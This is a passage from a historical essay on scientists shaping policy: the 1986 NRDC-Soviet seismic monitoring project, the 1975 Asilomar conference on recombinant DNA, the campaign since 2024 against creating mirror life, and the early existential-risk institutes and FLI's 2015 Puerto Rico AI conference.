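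Velikhov did not yet have all the permissions he needed. When the American seismologists reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, officials told them they could not go to the site. The Soviet military strongly opposed the experiment, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). To satisfy it, Velikhov and Cochran signed a memorandum saying that the research did not require recording nuclear tests, which meant the monitors would be switched off if Soviet testing resumed. The seismologists set up their first station on 9 July. The party leadership's formal approval, *CPSU CC Resolution* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986), has the same date.

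The resolution also required the propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a story on television. One of the American seismologists had told a reporter that the Soviets probably had reasons "other than just scientific", but that the experiments could still be valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*.

### What the stations showed

By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. They never showed that they could detect a Soviet test, because there were none until the moratorium ended on 26 February 1987, and after that a military official flew in before each test to seal the instruments. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that it took so long to get staff back to the sites that the stations were off about half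 the time. Cochran argued that this did not matter much, because the purpose was to verify that nobody was testing in secret.

The stations did provide useful information about the ground. Three American seismologists had argued that 40 stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if a country muffled its explosions in large cavities. Their argument assumed that quiet sites existed and that high-frequency waves travelled well through old, stable rock. Cochran reported that the first Kazakh data were consistent with both assumptions. If the assumptions held, a far smaller network than the Geneva experts had wanted in 1958 could handle a harder verification task. In September 1987 the team also set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity.

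The measurements also bore on the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The rock under the Kazakh site weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada does, so an explosion there looks bigger from far away than the same explosion in Nevada. Under the formula that American scientists used in 1959, M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is yield, a magnitude reading 0.3 units too high doubles the estimated yield, and a legal 150-kiloton test looks like a 300-kiloton one. Scientists in Kazakhstan could measure the difference between the sites by recording American tests, whose yields the US government knew. The preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

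The three stations, which the host could switch off, fell far short of a network of 25 that it could not. They were probably more valuable politically than technically. The black boxes offered in 1962 were never installed, whereas American scientists were now living beside their instruments in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel thinks the project had a bigger political impact than the moratorium, because it showed that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its territory.

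Its effect on the moratorium is less clear. By the spring of 1986 Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing, and Velikhov hoped that a working demonstration of verification would strengthen the case for waiting. The moratorium continued for seven months after the first station opened, but according to Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995), the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 probably also influenced Gorbachev's decision to extend it. Velikhov had come to the May workshop straight from the damaged reactor.

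On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey displayed the first Kazakh seismogram on the House floor. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. The proposal did not become law. The administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union eventually resumed its own tests.

### Centralised and open states

Evangelista attributes the same scientists' success in Moscow and failure in Washington to domestic structure, meaning how a state's institutions control who can reach its leaders and whether officials carry out a decision. Risse-Kappen (1994) makes a similar argument in *Ideas do not float freely*, based on a comparison of the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. He argues that experts who work across borders have to get into a country's political system and then build a winning coalition there,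 and that how hard each task is depends on the country.

In a centralised state, the first task is very hard. But an expert who gets in may need to convince only one person, and that person can then act. An open state has many entrances, among them Congress, the press and dozens of agencies, but people with the opposite view can use them too. Some invented numbers show what follows:

| Type of state | Chance of reaching someone who can decide | Chance that this person agrees | Chance that the decision survives | Overall |
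|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, with no friend at the top | 5% | 50% | 90% | 2% |
| Open | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Centralised, with a trusted go-between | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |

With these numbers, experts usually have a worse chance of influencing policy in centralised states than in less centralised ones, but occasionally a much better one. This fits the claim that their influence peaked under Gorbachev, and suggests that the peak depended heavily on Velikhov.

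Even Velikhov could not always persuade the Soviet leadership. On 7 February 1987 he proposed that Gorbachev invite Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret range where the Pentagon said the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused five days later, after its staff warned that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. Velikhov did take Americans there in 1989, including von Hippel, who found lasers that anyone in the West could buy for industrial use.

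Washington's refusal to join the moratorium is a weaker test of the argument than it first appears, because Reagan did not want a test ban. Cochran calls him the only president to actively oppose one. If he had wanted to stop testing, he could have done so without asking Congress, as Eisenhower had in 1958. The simplest explanation, which requires no theory of institutions, is that Gorbachev wanted a halt and Reagan did not.

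The treatment of the Soviet seismologists is also ambiguous. Evangelista points out that junior American officials made many of the decisions by following routine procedures, so export licences for sensitive equipment went through smoothly while visas ran into trouble. But the visa trouble does not look routine, because the administration twice limited Soviet seismologists to seven days in the country and kept them away from the station sites unless they first watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of a method for measuring yields that it wanted Moscow to accept. In October 1986 officials gave a different reason, saying that the scientists did not represent the Soviet government (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

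The two countries' domestic political structures help explain what happened next. American scientists who could not persuade the president kept lobbying Congress, which imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992 despite President George H. W. Bush's reluctance. Soviet scientists had no similar alternative if their leader refused. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

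Evangelista's strongest evidence is that Soviet scientists became less effective after 1989, when the political system opened up and they could campaign freely. Their opponents could now campaign too, and military officers in the new parliament defended testing. He adds that American scientists gained influence over their own government as their Russian colleagues lost it. But the Soviet economy was collapsing and Gorbachev was losing power at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of openness. Openness also helped some opponents of testing. A mass movement against the Semipalatinsk test site appeared in Kazakhstan, and in 1990 the Soviet government announced plans to close the site.

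### Economic strain and American pressure

On the main rival view, scientists played a small part. The Soviet economy could no longer support the arms race, Reagan's military spending and SDI made it more expensive to stay in, and any sensible leader would have looked for a way out. The historian John Lewis Gaddis titled a 1989 article "Hanging Tough Paid Off". This view has the advantage of explaining why Soviet policy changed on so many subjects at once, including some where foreign scientists had little to say.

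Risse-Kappen replies that such pressures cannot explain the specific content of the new policy. A country that needs to save money can do so in several ways, and letting American seismologists into Kazakhstan did not save any. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, thought the Soviet government accepted inspections because it expected to learn more from them than the Americans would. Evangelista answers that some of the most important Soviet concessions were unilateral, so Soviet inspectors got no access in return.

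The Soviet response to SDI is a harder case for both sides. Velikhov's committee argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat weapons in space. Gorbachev then announced that the Soviet Union would not copy SDI but would make an "asymmetric response" along these lines. Von Hippel gives the committee some of the credit, but a government short of money would have welcomed this advice from anyone. Velikhov had also taken part, around 1980, in an official review that rejected a Soviet plan for orbiting interceptors as too expensive and too vulnerable. Soviet experts had therefore reached the main conclusion before Reagan's SDI speech, with little need for American help.

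Western contacts probably mattered more in February 1987, when Velikhov organised a large international forum in Moscow. The Soviet government was refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States accepted limits on SDI. Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, told the forum that his government should drop this condition because SDI would be a "Maginot Line in space". Velikhov and others had said the same to Gorbachev in private. Von Hippel and colleagues think that Sakharov's public argument, which nobody effectively rebutted, helped persuade the leadership to change its position. They also say that planning for the forum put overwhelming pressure on the leadership to let Sakharov return to Moscow, which would mean that the foreign guests helped mostly by attending.

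At the same forum, West European researchers explained "non-offensive defence", an idea they had developed at Pugwash workshops. They argued that the best way to make Europe safer was to remove weapons suited to attack, especially tanks. Three of them and von Hippel later wrote to Gorbachev about it by invitation. In late 1988 he announced that he would remove 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, about half the Soviet total there. Economic strain could explain why he wanted a smaller army, and the letter could explain why he began with tanks, though von Hippel himself says only that it "probably" helped.

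American pressure is easiest to see in the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union was building in Siberia in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In September 1987 Velikhov took American congressmen to see the radar, which made the violation harder to deny. The next month Gorbachev offered to suspend construction, but George Shultz, the American secretary of state, insisted that the radar be dismantled. In 1989 Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government later began to dismantle the radar, as Shultz had demanded.

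I think Gorbachev wanted agreements more because of strain and pressure than because of the scientists. The scientists had more effect on what he offered and on whether foreigners believed him.

### After the Soviet Union

Contacts between Soviet and Western scientists continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff proposed that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads and use it as fuel in power stations. This would give Russian enterprises a financial reason to destroy warheads, whatever the treaties required. He wrote in a newsletter of the American Physical Society (1998) that officials responded bureaucratically, so he sent the idea to the *New York Times*. At von Hippel's prompting, he also presented it to Russian and American weapons specialists at a Washington meeting organised by the NRDC and the Federation of American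 Scientists. Over two decades the resulting agreement turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 Hiroshima bombs, into reactor fuel. Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Neff's Russian counterpart, had attended the Moscow workshop of May 1986 but did not speak.

This is one of the clearest cases of an expert's idea becoming policy, because the proposal is dated, the meeting is known, and the result closely resembles the proposal. Conditions were favourable because Russia badly needed money. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis on the scientists' part in American-Russian cooperation, finds that contacts from before the end of the Cold War were among the biggest reasons for the cooperation's early success. The thesis also describes how the scientists' influence faded once Russian scientists lost resources and bureaucratic interests deepened the divisions among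 them.

In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a founder who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The Nobel committee praised "their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". The committee could know that they had made these efforts, but the prize does not show how much the efforts achieved.

Many of the agreements that supporters connect with Pugwash have since lapsed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban, which has 178 ratifications but has never entered into force. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

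Von Hippel blames the public's loss of interest after the Cold War, which let the weapons establishment regain control of American policy. That is plausible for the United States, where scientists had needed the support of Congress, which in turn had needed voters who cared. It explains less about Russia, where power is centralised again. Velikhov remained in public life there and, under Vladimir Putin, became the first chairman of the Civic Chamber, a body meant to connect citizens with officials. In his memoir he illustrated the chamber's difficulties with a joke about a man whose lawyer tells him that he has a right to do something but can't do it.

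Pugwash still invites people in a personal capacity and has no formal membership. It promises independence from political, religious and business interference, though its public description does not name its funders. In July 2025 a meeting at the Royal Society in London marked 70 years since the Russell-Einstein manifesto. Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, used the occasion to call for a revival of disarmament. He also listed the organisation's more recent work, including unofficial talks on Iran's nuclear programme and a visit to North Korea in 2004. He says Pugwash meetings between Indians and Pakistanis promoted progress on Kashmir and nuclear issues, but he does not name a decision that either government changed because of them.

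## Biologists on dangerous research: Asilomar in 1975 and mirror life since 2024

Biologists who worry about dangerous experiments can decline to do them, whereas the physicists at Pugwash needed governments to sign treaties and dismantle missiles. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their research on recombinant DNA, which they make by splicing genes from one organism into the DNA of another. In February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California and agreed on rules for resuming the research. Since December 2024 another group has been trying to prevent anyone from ever creating mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life.

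### A voluntary pause

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from Simian Virus 40, which can cause cancer in animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a biologist who had discussed the work with Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz, told Berg that this might be dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he put the experiment on hold, as Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

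One laboratory's caution was no longer enough after a scientific meeting in 1973, where the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The participants were excited and worried, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee called on scientists to postpone three types of experiment until an international conference could assess them.

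The committee could not enforce its request, but apparently every laboratory complied, including those of scientists who thought the fears exaggerated. The request was temporary and came from some of the most eminent people in the field. The committee had also kept the list of experiments short, partly so that colleagues would accept it.

### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

About 140 people attended, most of them biologists. The organisers chose them mainly for their work in the field, and to some extent for their concern about its consequences. A few companies took part, as did speakers on law and ethics. Many journalists came too, and Berg later said that their presence kept the conference from looking like a secretive meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to live with. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA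 Molecules* records that the money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation.

Critics noticed that the organisers had left out experts in public health and environmental science. Judging whether a new bacterium could spread requires knowledge of infectious disease and of how microbes live outside a laboratory, and most participants probably knew little about either.

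The organisers also kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore think the conference succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions. One of its working groups nevertheless warned about military uses and recommended an international treaty to ban them.

The organisers doubted until the end that the participants would agree on anything, so they planned to issue the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA harmed someone. By most accounts his talk frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day. The participants then insisted on voting and approved the organisers' draft overwhelmingly. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer,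 voted against it, as did James Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

### Matching experiments to containment

The recommendations relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory. Biological containment weakens the organism, so that it should die if it gets out. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more of both it needed. The Academy's executive committee approved the final text on 20 May 1975, according to the National Academy of Sciences. The scheme had four levels of containment and a list of experiments that nobody should do yet:

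| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creating new combinations that are unlikely to make the host more harmful | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
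| Moderate | Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened hosts |
| High | Creating organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of outgoing air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins | Postponement |

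An NIH committee turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The NIH made them a condition of its grants, so a university laboratory that ignored them risked losing its funding. Similar bodies in other countries adopted the recommendations. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but apparently did so more strictly than most universities, since they had more money to spend on safety. When no evidence of danger appeared, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by 2015 few of them still constrained research.

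### How much Asilomar achieved

People usually describe Asilomar as a success, and its influence is easier to establish than Pugwash's. Sixteen months after the meeting, the agency that had helped to pay for it issued rules based on its recommendations. The people who had to change their behaviour were largely those who had attended, so historians do not have to guess what a party leader was thinking.

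The conference made less difference than this suggests, because some sort of rules would probably have followed without it. The public was already worried about science, the Academy was already involved, and many participants expected outsiders to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. The conference did give the scientists control over the content of the rules, including the freedom to relax them quickly.

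This is also the main complaint against them. Sheldon Krimsky, whose history *Genetic Alchemy* appeared in 1982, objected that the participants mostly assessed experiments they wanted to do themselves, and ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. He also noted that the organisers would not publish one working group's dissent at length beside the main recommendations. He suggested they feared that visible disagreement would encourage others to take over. Another historian, Henry Bourne, drew on Cohen and Boyer to make a harsher claim, that scientists at Asilomar were afraid to speak or vote honestly. But Cohen and Boyer had reason to resent restrictions on their own method, and the vote was so lopsided that a few intimidated voters would not have changed the result.

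There is better evidence of ordinary self-interest. Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his. Specialists at a conference can correct this bias by checking one another's experiments, but not if they all want to do similar ones.

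The public soon became involved. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Congress also considered restricting the research but passed no law. Berg believed that Congress lost interest because of the prospect of commercial products.

Leaving out weapons made agreement easier, but the rules then applied mainly to people who weren't hiding their work. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Adding weapons to the agenda would hardly have stopped it. Baltimore has also said that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than engineered ones, and that worry about engineered organisms probably distracted people from natural ones.

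Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly harmless, so the precautions had little to prevent. They improved laboratory habits at a time when scientists from other fields, untrained in handling microbes, were rushing into the work. But the weakened bacteria that biologists developed for biological containment were hardier than they had believed.

Grace gives an example of why containment might have failed against a worse danger. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. The argument for never creating mirror life depends on the same reasoning.

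### The danger from mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. Enzymes and immune cells recognise other molecules largely by shape, so they often cannot bind to the mirror form. Chemists already put mirror components in some drugs to make them last longer in the body.

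A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these molecules at once. Evolution could not produce one, since it would have to change everything simultaneously, but a laboratory eventually might. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, argue that the result could be catastrophic. Their argument has several steps:

- It could find food. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are available in many natural environments and inside animals.
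- It could get into the body. Bacteria regularly slip through small injuries in the skin and the lining of the gut, and normally the immune system kills them.
- The immune system might not respond. To make antibodies, the body usually has to cut a foreign protein into pieces and display them to immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies.
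- Little would control it outdoors. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" (*Science*, 2024) concludes that lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, cannot be ruled out. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could use them to treat every forest and field.

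The biologists who warned against creating mirror bacteria considered the kind of containment that Asilomar had recommended and rejected it. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and once it existed someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. A rough calculation shows why reducing accidents is not enough. Suppose twenty laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for ten years, each with a 1% chance of an escape every year. The chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Making each laboratory ten times safer would lower this to about 18%, which is still far too high if one escape could be irreversible.

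They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would be safe. They also want to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggest monitoring sales of some of the ingredients. They oppose new restrictions on other research with mirror molecules. They think mirror bacteria would have few benefits to weigh against the risk, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

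### How the authors came together

In February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their leading candidates, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That same year, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy began to fund biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Ornes reports that someone in the funder's biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life, and Esvelt began reading to find out whether it was worth worrying about.

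Some of the scientists who might have built mirror cells later came to oppose building them. The working group behind the *Science* paper had 38 members from ten countries. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, it included two Nobel laureates and holders of a 2019 National Science Foundation grant for work on mirror cells. The group's members wrote in a personal capacity and said most of them had been sceptical at first. Their change of mind is better evidence than a lifelong campaigner's warning would be, because some of them had to give up a project they had hoped to complete.

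As at Asilomar, the specialists drew a line that left most of their own current work on the permitted side. The paper says that most research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells should continue, and several of its authors work on one or the other. One of them, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, according to BBC Science Focus. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, used non-living components to assemble a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but the paper names building an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts as one route to a mirror one. The authors may well be right that this research is worth the risk.

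A new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, now organises much of the discussion, and eleven of the paper's authors sit on its advisory committee. The J. Craig Venter Institute lists Oehm and the fund's James Smith as key staff on the subject. The institute says neither it nor its staff received money for the research.

### Meetings and first results

The first large gathering after the paper came out was at Asilomar in February 2025, where several hundred people marked the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. (A conference on artificial intelligence had also been held there in 2017.) This time the agenda included biological weapons, synthetic cells and organisms intended for release, such as engineered crops. An organiser of the last theme writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking of 1975 equated physical containment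 with safety, which makes little sense for an organism designed to live outdoors. It also makes little sense for mirror bacteria, if even a very good laboratory could not contain them well enough.

In June 2025 scientists, ethicists and policymakers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The Debrief reported a consensus there that self-regulation would not be enough. Asilomar's participants, by contrast, had hoped that their own rules would make outside regulation unnecessary. Organisers also planned meetings in Manchester and Singapore, and the National University of Singapore co-hosted another in September 2026.

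By late 2026 the campaign had produced several results:

- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, refused to pay for the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to define red lines.
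- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports.
- The United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

The American decision is the only one of these with the force of a major government behind it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Six words in a footnote add the creation of mirror organisms to that definition. The administration released the policy on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

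President Trump had ordered the policy in May 2025, amid anger about laboratory research and the origins of Covid-19, so the scientists did not have to persuade him to restrict dangerous biology. They had an argument ready when the opportunity came. The policy would almost certainly have appeared without them, but probably without the footnote, since few officials had any reason to think about mirror organisms before December 2024.

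Like the NIH guidelines, the policy does not bind institutions that receive no federal money, which are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Institutions that do receive federal money must report dangerous privately funded work every year. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

These endorsements are also less independent of one another than they look in a list. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and several of the *Science* authors spoke there. Matthew Nicotra, another of those authors, helped write Glickstein (2026), *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which RAND published in November. Co-hosts of the Singapore meeting wrote the article in The Straits Times. A minister who hears the same warning from five bodies may therefore be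 hearing from many of the same people. Small fields often work this way, and it fits Haas's account of how a network carries its ideas into institutions.

### What sceptical biologists reply

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to survive poorly and compete badly with ordinary ones, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, and their rivals have had billions of years to adapt. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, the paper in *Science*, accepts that food would be a handicap but says that freedom from viruses and predators might outweigh it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

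Scientists are also uncertain how the immune system would respond to mirror bacteria. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies, and at least one study suggests that some of them prefer right-handed amino acids, so it might produce antibodies against mirror bacteria after all. Scientists had not done the experiments to test this, according to a paper from the National Academies. Some of those experiments could use mirror proteins, without building anything that reproduces. But they could not show how a mirror bacterium would fare in a forest.

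The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the 2025 workshop, shows that participants disagreed on most of the important questions. One speaker pointed out that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, and another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could be an important step towards a mirror cell that can reproduce itself.

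Other critics object to the timing. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quoted one who thought scientists were warning about a hypothetical danger decades away to avoid arguing about the origin of Covid and the regulation of gain-of-function research. The American policy counts against this suspicion, because it restricts both mirror life and gain-of-function research in the same document. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist quoted in the same article, thinks mirror organisms could arrive in five years, while Glickstein and colleagues estimate ten to thirty.

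### Whether restraint will be easier this time

| | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Mirror life in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of funding | One agency paid for most of the American research | Many public and private funders could pay, in many countries |
| Laboratories able to do the work | Suddenly many, because the new method was easy | None yet |
| Commercial interest | A few companies, with no products yet | Strong interest in mirror molecules, little in mirror bacteria |
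| Rivalry between states | Weapons were off the agenda | A concern from the start, especially between the United States and China |

The most favourable difference is that nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Doing so would require large investments and major technical advances, so a refusal by the main funders could matter a great deal. But the restraint is therefore mostly untested. In 1974 scientists put off experiments they could have started at once, whereas nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium and chosen not to. The earlier pause also had to last only seven months, while this one would have to last indefinitely. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who co-wrote the *Science* paper, has said that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

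Commercial interest could become the biggest obstacle. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved. The campaign on mirror bacteria has started early enough to do that, but it is already late for mirror molecules. A mirror ribosome might produce mirror proteins for drugs more cheaply than chemists can, so a drug company might want to take the step that Ellington would consider forbidding. John Glass, another of the *Science* authors, imagines a future company that promises to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

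Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, because the field was small then and competition and commercial pressure have grown since. Rivalry between states is another obstacle. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that an approach confined to American allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent, and advises the United States to engage China early and openly. Secret research would be especially dangerous, because a government that suspected a rival of working on mirror bacteria might start its own programme.

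On the other hand, if the *Science* paper is right, a mirror bacterium would make a very poor weapon, since it would eventually infect the attacker's own people and crops. China and the United States therefore share an interest in preventing it that they would not share in limiting a useful weapon. The working group also included scientists from Chinese institutions, who can make the case at home as Soviet physicists once did for limits on missile defence. There is no public evidence yet that any of them has persuaded China's leaders to act.

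## Scientists and philosophers on existential risk: institutes and conferences since 2005

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University to study what could end human history and how much effort people should spend on preventing it. His questions were broader than those of the biologists worried about recombinant DNA and mirror life, who had particular experiments in mind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, in 2014. All three came to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the main dangers. Most of their founders did not build AI systems, so they had to persuade the people who did.

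### Founders and disciplines

FHI's first money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, at the time the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough reports an institute legend that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors.

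Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematical logic, AI and computational neuroscience, and he looked for people who could work on questions with no established method. They included Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. The researchers did not have to teach. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, says that staff had contracts of two or three years and that FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of them. Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

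FHI was mainly a research institute, but it also held conferences. Its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks brought together specialists who had been working separately. At its first conference on AI, in January 2011, Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk, and participants received an early draft of *Superintelligence*, the book Bostrom published in 2014.

CSER's founders were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, 2017). FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director. Tallinn also co-founded FLI with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. FLI was the most like Pugwash of the three bodies, because its best-known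 early work was holding private conferences.

### What the philosophers supplied

People had worried about human extinction long before 2005. Philosophers defined existential risk as a single category that included asteroids, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI, so that governments and donors could compare these threats. They also argued that reducing them should take priority over almost everything else.

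The argument relies on the number of people who could live in the future. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could live on it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, or 100 million, expected lives.

Many people reject the argument because it treats a person who never exists as a loss comparable to a death. Also, nobody can tell in practice whether a particular policy lowers the risk by such a tiny amount or raises it. But a government can take extinction seriously without accepting the argument, because a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would mean about 80 million expected deaths.

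FHI's researchers also studied how to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. One team asked how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance were 1 in 87,000 each year, our species would have had about a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true figure is probably lower. This suggested that any large risk of extinction this century would come mainly from human activity.

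Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand studied a different problem, which is that a calculation of a very small risk may simply be wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | calculation sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | calculation flawed) × P(flawed)

Physicists might calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their calculation is badly flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of error adds a one-in-a-million risk, making the total about a thousand times what they calculated. A sceptic can raise the same objection to philosophers' estimates of how much a policy would reduce existential risk, because those also depend on arguments that may be flawed.

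### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

FLI held its first large conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015, bringing AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the organisers did not announce it until it was over. Journalists could not attend. The Chatham House Rule normally lets participants repeat what they hear without saying who said it, but the organisers used a stricter version that required a speaker's permission to share anything. Tallinn, FLI and CSER paid for the meeting.

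The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Five of them, including all three founders of DeepMind, worked for technology companies. The speakers debated whether human-level AI was possible and what might follow. The schedule included long afternoon breaks for discussion on the beach.

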